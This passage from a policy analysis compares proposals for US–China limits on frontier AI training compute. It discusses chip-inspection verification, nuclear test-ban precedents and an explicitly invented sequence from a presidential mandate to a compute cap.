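| Parallel exchange (Sheehan) | Real but may not last | Unknown | Not needed | Low, as nobody promises anything |
| Red lines (Triolo) | Tighter controls could endanger talks | No deadline given | Needs technical experts in the room | Not stated |
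| Larger lead, then limits (McGuire) | Eight months, which is too little | Models double in ability every four months | Impossible now | High until China fears reprisal |
| Joint slowdown (Center for American Progress) | Matters less than the shared danger | Very short | Tools still missing | Lower if both fear losing control |
| Treaty now (Scher and colleagues) | Not worth the danger | Delay weakens the limits | Possible by tracking chips | High enough to need inspectors and penalties |

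Estimates of the lead vary partly because they measure different things. *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (Institute for Peace & Diplomacy, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers concluded in 2026 that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed. McGuire estimates that this year China will make only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms. Both could be right, since Chinese companies can imitate American models and rent or smuggle American chips. The gap in chips matters more for a cap on training, because the country with more chips would reach the cap first and give up more by respecting it.

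If models do double in ability every four months, as McGuire says, they would double six times during two years of tightening controls, a 64-fold increase. That figure is only a rough guide, because ability is not a single quantity. Still, McGuire's plan assumes that nothing irreversible happens in those two years. Sheehan's plan has the same weakness, though he admits it. R Street's critics can also fairly ask how long it thinks talking will be enough.

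McGuire goes too far in calling verification "impossible", and Scher and colleagues' confidence in it is untested. Inspectors can already count the chips in a large declared data centre, but nobody has yet shown that they could tell what thousands of chips were computing or find a well-hidden site of moderate size.

Sceptics have precedents for their worry that China would cheat. CNAS (2026), though it favours talks, says Beijing complied poorly with a 2015 cybersecurity agreement. But China also shows signs of taking the dangers seriously for its own reasons. According to a report by the research group Concordia AI, cited in Jewish World Review, the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. This doesn't prove that the government would obey a cap, but it makes Chinese officials less likely to regard one purely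 as an American trick.

### Leaders first or trials first

CNAS proposes that the presidents first restate broad principles for military AI and order their armed forces to work out the details. That would give officials a mandate and make it hard for a ministry that disliked the talks to block them. The risk is that leaders agree on something nobody can check, as they may have done in Shenzhen.

Other analysts would start with technical preparation. IFP, an American think tank, wants the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points to American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It concludes that a record of contact between experts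 can be critical to later cooperation. Unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University, held since 2019, helped prepare the Geneva meeting, according to Tech Policy Press, but the meeting still failed.

A treaty limiting nuclear tests shows what can happen when leaders set a limit before settling how to verify it, and when technical work comes before the verification rules. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a ban on underground tests above 150 kilotons. As with a compute threshold, inspectors had to measure the size of an event, not just detect it. Distant instruments gave uncertain readings, the United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, and the Senate did not approve the treaty. In August and September 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. Negotiators then wrote new verification rules,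 and the treaty took effect in December 1990, more than sixteen years after the leaders signed it.

Scientists could not have entered a foreign test site without the leaders' permission, and the leaders' numerical limit was hard to defend until scientists had shown how to measure it. The best order for AI may be a short mandate from the presidents, then trials, and then a decision on the limit. The naval agreement of 1972 went faster partly because the navies negotiated it themselves and Nixon's visit to Moscow gave them a date for signing.

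The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to start with an American law slowing the most advanced AI development. The law would not need China's consent, and it would slow Chinese companies too by leaving them weaker American models to learn from. It would also give negotiators a working system to extend abroad. But if Chinese companies depend less on American models than the project assumes, the United States would lose part of its lead.

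### Two governments or many

Nearly all these proposals start with Washington and Beijing. Singer expects the two to build a foundation that other countries can use. MacCarthy and Schonander imagine their exchange growing into a network of specialised officials from many countries that would have no power to regulate. Knight and Singer would also involve Britain, whose AI Security Institute could talk to each power when the two were not talking to each other.

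The partial test ban of 1963 is a useful precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it in Moscow and then invited other countries to join. More than 100 signed within about two months. A conference of 100 governments could hardly have written it as quickly. But France stayed out and kept testing, and China, which had no part in drafting the treaty, denounced it and exploded its first bomb the following year.

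China could now help the United States write the rules, but an agreement between the two would leave out governments that host data centres or supply parts for chips. Those governments could undermine a cap on training compute by letting foreign companies train models on their territory. The United States and China could set the cap and test the inspections themselves, but they would need Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the Gulf states to join before the cap took effect. If those governments saw the text only once it was finished, some would probably reject it, as China rejected the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963.

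### An illustrative sequence

The following sequence is an illustration, with invented dates and numbers. No government has proposed it.

| Step | Decision | Responsible officials | Likely point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate, December 2026 | To hold one trial inspection in each country and report on it | The presidents, with a text from Bessent and He Lifeng | Tariffs or chip controls become part of the price |
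| Inspection trial, spring 2027 | Which data centres to open, and what counts as success | The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a Chinese laboratory | Security agencies refuse the visitors or their sensors |
| Notification, from January 2028 | To report every training run above 10^26 FLOP before it starts | The US Commerce Department and China's industry ministry | Congress passes no law, or armed forces hide their runs |
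| Cap, from January 2029 | The largest permitted run, and the response to a violation | The presidents, the Senate or Congress, and China's leadership | A company is about to exceed the cap, or one side will not accept penalties |

The presidents could give the mandate at the G20 summit in Miami. The mandate should name an agency and a date, and state that the trial commits nobody to a cap. China would probably ask for relief from chip controls. Washington could answer that an inspection in each country is a fair exchange in itself. That might also satisfy a Chinese expert, quoted by aisafetychina, who insists on reciprocity and rejects risk rules that America defines alone.

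For the trial, each country would offer a data centre with 1,000 older chips and no secrets. The host would mix hidden training runs with ordinary work, and the visitors would try to find them with current sensors. At the false-alarm rate in Kimpson's experiment, 1,000 chips would raise about 19,000 false alarms a week. If the visitors responded only when at least ten chips raised an alarm within the same minute, and the errors were independent, false alarms would trigger a response about once every three weeks. A training run on hundreds of chips should trigger one at once. The errors may not be independent, because many chips often change tasks together. Only a trial would show the two presidents whether the errors are independent.

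Notification would reveal developers' plans for training runs without forbidding any of them. At the speed assumed earlier, a developer with 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so a report after the start might come too late. California and New York already require companies to report serious incidents, and China's rules also require rapid reporting, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, but those duties begin only after something has gone wrong. No American federal law requires a company to announce a training run in advance, so Congress would probably have to act to require notification, even before anyone discussed a cap.

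The presidents should not set the size of the cap while they are in Miami. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a training run of 10^27 FLOP at the start of 2029 would achieve roughly what 9 × 10^27 would today. The presidents would also need to decide beforehand what happens if the sensors find a forbidden run, because a government that has just caught its rival cheating will not want to negotiate penalties.

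Supporters of an immediate treaty would object that two years is too long, and on McGuire's figure models would be about 64 times more capable by then. One answer is for both countries to promise in the mandate not to start any run above 10^27 FLOP until the trial is over. Satellites and intelligence agencies could watch the few sites large enough for such a run. But Trump would have to accept this temporary cap before the trial had given him any evidence that China would comply.
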